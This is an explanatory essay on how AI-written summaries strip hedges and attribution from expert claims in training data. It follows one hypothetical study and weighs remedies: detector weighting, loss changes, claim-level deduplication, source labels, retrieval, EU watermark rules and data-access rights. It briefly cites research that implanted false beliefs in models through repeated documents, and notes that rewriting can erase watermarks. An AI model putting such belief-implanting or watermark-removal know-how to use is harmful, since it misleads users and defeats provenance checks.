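A developer could do without detectors by keeping only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare such text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, a material manufacturers need for some sensitive instruments. They also warn that date stamps are easy to change.

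Unlike steel, medical knowledge goes out of date. A model trained only on the older text would have no information about Dr Osei's study, drugs approved after 2022, or opinions that experts have revised since then. If a user asked about the compound, the model would have to guess or search the web, where it might find the AI summaries that the developer had tried to avoid.

### Weighting text instead of deleting it

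A detector's score can determine how often a text appears in training. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, gave each text a weight proportional to

(1 − *q*)*ᵇ*,

where *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote the text, and *b* controls how strongly the score counts. If *b* is 1, a text with a *q* of 0.2 is four times as likely to enter the training set as one with a *q* of 0.8. If *b* is 2, it is 16 times as likely.

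The team repeatedly trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of Wikipedia articles and the models' own output. Models trained on the whole mixture got worse over the generations, while those trained on the weighted selection did not. Final perplexity was 1.5 to 26 per cent lower with weighting, depending on the model, the mixture and how the model generated text. The detector was only 86 per cent accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

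When human and synthetic text were equally common, weighting even beat a perfect filter that deleted all the synthetic text. Extra training may explain part of the gain, because the weighted method drew 1.5 times as many texts as the mixture contained, with repeats, while the filter kept only half of the mixture. The models had at most 360 million parameters, and the team measured how well they predicted and wrote text rather than whether they got facts right.

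In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the training penalty instead of using a separate detector. They had noticed that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of its own output. When the model gives the right token a probability *p* above a threshold, such as 0.9, their penalty is zero and the model learns nothing from that token. At or below the threshold, the usual penalty of −ln *p* applies. In their tests, models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance collapsed.

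This rule would limit the effect of repetition on an expert's claim. Suppose 400 summaries say that the compound "helps" and three papers say that it "may". A model that matched these frequencies would give "helps" a probability of 99 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, the summaries would stop raising that probability once it passed 90 per cent, while the papers would keep lowering it, so it would settle near 90 per cent.

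However, the same calculation can make an error more probable when the majority is right. If 999 pages state a fact correctly and one gets it wrong, the error's probability could rise from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The effect may be smaller in real models because they also learn from context, but a developer would need to test for it. The method also relies on a model's confidence in its own output, but the web contains text from many other models.

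### Giving the original more weight

The Olmo team repeated some of its best pages seven times. If a developer did the same with Dr Osei's three primary documents and used each of the 40 summaries once, 21 of the 61 texts, or 34 per cent, would have the right wording. Each primary document would need to appear 14 times for the three together to outnumber the summaries.

This measure applies when the corpus is mixed, after filtering. The evidence for it is indirect. Slocum and colleagues found that repeating a small set of documents instilled plausible claims about as well as using many different documents. They were implanting false claims, but repetition should help instill cautious claims too.

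A primary source can also be wrong. Giving papers extra weight in training would have reinforced both bixonimania and "vegetative electron microscopy". The extra weight would help a model learn what an expert wrote, but the developer would still need other evidence to judge whether the expert was right.

### Counting one study once

Ordinary deduplication would keep all 40 summaries of Dr Osei's paper because their wording differs. Claim-level deduplication would group pages that report the same finding from the same study and limit their combined weight in training. If the 40 summaries together counted as one document, the three originals would make up 75 per cent of the total.

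Software could build the groups by following links, matching paper titles, or having a model extract the claim, the expert's name and the study from each page. The last method is the hardest, because the software has little to match when the only source named in a summary is "experts".

The groups must be based on the study as well as the claim. Ten independent trials finding that a compound works are much stronger evidence than one, and a developer who merged them because they agree would discard the extra evidence. Lindqvist's objection would also need its own group, or it could be overlooked in the larger one.

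Lowering the weight of the summaries may be better than deleting all but one. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped a model apply a claim in related tasks, so deletion might leave a model able to recite Dr Osei's finding but less able to use it. Researchers don't appear to have trained a model on a corpus deduplicated by claim. The reason to try it is that repetition swayed models in experiments such as the one by Schuster and colleagues.

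### Labelling sources during training

A developer could put a short label before each document, such as "journal article by Osei" or "AI summary of Osei's article". The model might then learn that "may help" tends to follow the first label and "helps" the second. This would keep the summaries in the corpus without treating them as the same as the article.

Experiments on whether naming sources affects what models learn have had mixed results. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their models learned to favour a consistently reliable source, but Slocum and colleagues found that naming sources made no difference.

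A user's question arrives without a label, so the developer also has to steer the model toward the journal's version. The developer could do this by adding the journal label to the model's instructions or by training the model further on answers that follow primary sources. If a detector assigned the labels, its mistakes would become part of the training data.

### Checking rewritten pages against the originals

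Distortion is easiest to check for in rephrased data, because the developer has both the original page and the rewritten one. A checker could compare the names, numbers, people studied and certainty of each claim in the two versions. If the rewrite failed the check, the developer could use the original page.

This makes an imperfect checker more useful here than elsewhere. The judge in the earlier example flagged 75 of 100 unfaithful texts but also 225 of 900 faithful ones. If those texts were rewritten pages and the developer replaced all 300 flagged ones with the originals, distorted rewrites would fall from 10 to 2.5 per cent of the pages. The false alarms would do little harm, since each one only puts an original page back into the corpus.

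Checking takes computing power, but developers may be able to use less of it for rewriting. In the largest model Niklaus and colleagues trained, replacing a 1-billion-parameter rewriter with a 12-billion-parameter one raised the average benchmark score by only 0.21 points.

The checker must look specifically for lost hedges, which the audit of rephrased medical text did not do. The checker also can't restore anything that was missing from the web page before the rewrite. If the page was already an AI summary that referred only to "experts", a faithful rewrite would do the same.

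### Retrieving the paper when answering

A chatbot can find and read Dr Osei's paper before answering. This can improve the answer without changing the model's own belief, so it could help even if training had taught the model the overstated version. It also works for papers published after training.

Liu's experiment with game-playing agents supports going back to the original record. But a search for the compound may return mostly summaries, since AI-written articles were overrepresented in the top results in Yu and colleagues' simulation. A search tool that grouped pages by study could put the paper first and show one summary instead of nine.

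The answering model can still distort the paper. The models that Belem and colleagues tested distorted abstracts they had been given. A chatbot could reduce this risk by quoting Dr Osei's main sentence exactly, and simple software could check the quotation against the paper.

### Marks on AI-written text

Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has required all companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to mark the output in a way software can read. The duty began on 2 August for new systems, and an amending law gave older systems four more months, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this grace period has expired and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

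The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the same duty in another way. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. The list doesn't include xAI, whose model writes Grokipedia, or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

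The code normally requires two kinds of mark. The first is signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to a file to record whether AI made or changed the content. The press standards body IPTC (2026) says that C2PA, whose notes are also called content credentials, is the only existing technology that fits the code's description. The second is a watermark within the content.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. Text copied from a PDF into a web page loses the PDF's credential. Text extracted by a crawler loses it too, unless the developer reads the credential first and stores it with the text.

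A text watermark survives copying because it is a pattern in the choices between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that light editing probably leaves some of the pattern, but replacing every word removes it. A second model that rewrites a page for training data could therefore erase the first model's watermark.

Partial rewriting weakens the evidence too. In the earlier example, the watermark favoured 140 of a text's 200 tokens. If someone replaced half of the words at random, about 120 favoured tokens would remain. An unwatermarked text would have that many by chance about once in 350 times. Olmo 3 had 9.7 billion web pages after deduplication, so a developer who used 120 as the cut-off could wrongly flag up to 28 million of them.

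Factual text also leaves less room for a watermark. Anthropic cites the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can come next. An accurate summary of Dr Osei's study needs her name, the number 84 and the words "mild insomnia", and a watermark should not change any of these. The code also exempts very short text. Its limit is 200 tokens, which Uuk (2026) puts at roughly 150 words in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The sentence "Experts say the compound helps people fall asleep" is far below that limit.

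Each company has its own watermark key, so a developer would have to check a page with every company's detector. Anthropic promised in August to offer one soon. For plain text, the code lets companies restrict detector access to verified experts with a legitimate need. Its examples include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but not companies building training corpora. A developer could at least check for its own model's watermark, so that the model's output doesn't re-enter its training data unnoticed.

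Even a developer with the key to every watermark would learn only that a model had been involved in producing a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic says that proofreading may leave too few changes to detect, but that Claude's translations do carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A developer who deleted all watermarked text would therefore lose many translated papers by experts who don't write in English.

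### Labels that readers can see

EU law also requires some publishers to label AI-written text for readers. The duty covers text on matters of public interest, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood says include public health and scientific developments open to public debate. An AI summary of Dr Osei's study on a health website would probably qualify.

But the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* limit the labelling duty to text without human review or editorial control. Stephenson Harwood says the review must be substantive and that a material change by AI afterwards cancels the exemption. An editor could still review a summary carefully without noticing that it dropped an expert's "may", and the site wouldn't have to label it. So a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that it is accurate.

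The label may also disappear when a page is added to a corpus. Publishers can use an official icon, but software that extracts only text would normally discard it. A sentence at the top of the article is more likely to survive. None of these rules adds marks to AI-written pages published before August 2026.

Marking originals may work better than marking AI copies. A person who passes off an AI summary as human writing has a reason to remove the mark, whereas a journal has a reason to keep a credential that proves it published a paper. Camera manufacturers already use the C2PA standard to record where a picture came from. If journals signed their PDFs this way, developers could identify primary sources and give them more weight.

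### A right to human-written text?

Burden and colleagues argue that some companies should have to share text from before 2022. Companies that run email, messaging and spelling-correction services hold large private collections of human writing from that time. If AI-written text damages later models, these companies will have an advantage over newcomers, who may be unable to buy similar text.

One proposal is for a trusted body, such as an international organisation, to hold the text and charge royalties when developers train on it. The holders would receive reasonable compensation, some of the money could go to the main contributors, and non-commercial researchers might pay nothing. For sensitive material, developers could train a model where the text is stored, so nobody has to hand over a copy.

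Such access is hard to get under existing law. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would normally have to show that the data's holder dominates its market and that its refusal to share hinders competitors without good justification. The holder could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy. If the newcomer won, a court would still have to decide whether access meant a copy of the data, a connection to it or only permission to train on it. Germany introduced a rule for such claims in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it hasn't yet proved effective, perhaps because young companies that depend on investors can't plan around long lawsuits.

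A new right may also be unnecessary. Anyone can use Common Crawl's older pages, so newcomers mainly lack private messages and paywalled work. Private messages raise the strongest privacy objections and probably contain few published expert claims. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst forms of model collapse unlikely as long as developers keep old data. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is uncertain, but argue that lawmakers should act as a precaution because any harm will become harder to undo.

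Access to old text would preserve older expert claims, but not Dr Osei's, which is new. For her claim, developers need access to recent papers and to transcripts of talks and interviews. Royalties could help if they paid experts and journalists to keep producing such material.

### What tools, publishers and experts can do

A claim is easiest to preserve when it is first summarised, because the original is still at hand. A summarising tool can copy the expert's main sentence word for word, name the speaker beside it and link to the source. Instructions to preserve the expert's level of certainty help, but many changes still occur, so the tool should also compare its summary with the original before showing it.

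Publishers can put the expert's name and the paper's title in the same sentence as the claim. A link in a list at the bottom of the page is less useful, because some extraction software removes such lists. Publishers can also date the claim and update the page if the expert withdraws it.

Experts can publish a short statement of what they found. Dr Osei might write:

In December 2026, Dr Osei wrote, "We don't yet know whether this compound helps people sleep. In my study of 84 adults with mild insomnia, it may have helped them fall asleep faster. My colleague Lindqvist disputes the result."

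The statement begins with the uncertainty, so a tool that keeps only the first sentence would still include it. It uses the past tense for the result and specifies who was studied. Dr Osei could put it in the paper's abstract and on her university's website, where crawlers can reach it without a subscription. After an interview, she could post a similar statement about anything she said that isn't in the paper.

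No one appears to have tested whether statements like Dr Osei's change what later models learn. The test by Berman and colleagues offers some indirect support, since GPT-5.1 almost always named the right author when the name stood next to the quotation. But a model can shorten Dr Osei's statement as easily as it can shorten her paper, and 40 summaries could still outnumber the statement.

### Which parts of Dr Osei's claim would survive?

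The table applies each measure to the six parts of the claim: the speaker, the proposition, its scope, its certainty, the evidence for it, and how other experts regard it. The entries are inferences, since researchers haven't tested these measures on claims like hers.

| Measure | Parts it could protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting AI-written text or giving it less weight | All six, but only if originals remain that contain them | Also affects accurate summaries and polished papers |
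| Giving her paper more weight | Speaker, proposition, scope, certainty and evidence | Leaves out Lindqvist's objection unless it also gets more weight |
| Counting all summaries of her study once | Scope, certainty and standing among peers | Software must connect each summary to the study |
| Labelling sources in training | Speaker and evidence, if the label names her and the study | The model may ignore the label |
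| Checking rewritten pages | Any part that the original page contains | Can't restore what that page had already lost |
| Retrieving her paper | Speaker, proposition, scope, certainty and evidence | The model may still drop her "may" |
| Watermarks and AI labels | None directly | They indicate AI involvement, whether or not the claim is accurate |
| Publishing her short statement | All six | Other people and models may shorten it |

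Lindqvist's objection is the hardest part to preserve, because it may not appear in Dr Osei's paper. Dr Osei's short statement will include it only if she is willing to publicise a criticism of her own work. Otherwise, developers and search tools would have to find Lindqvist's reply and connect it to Dr Osei's study.
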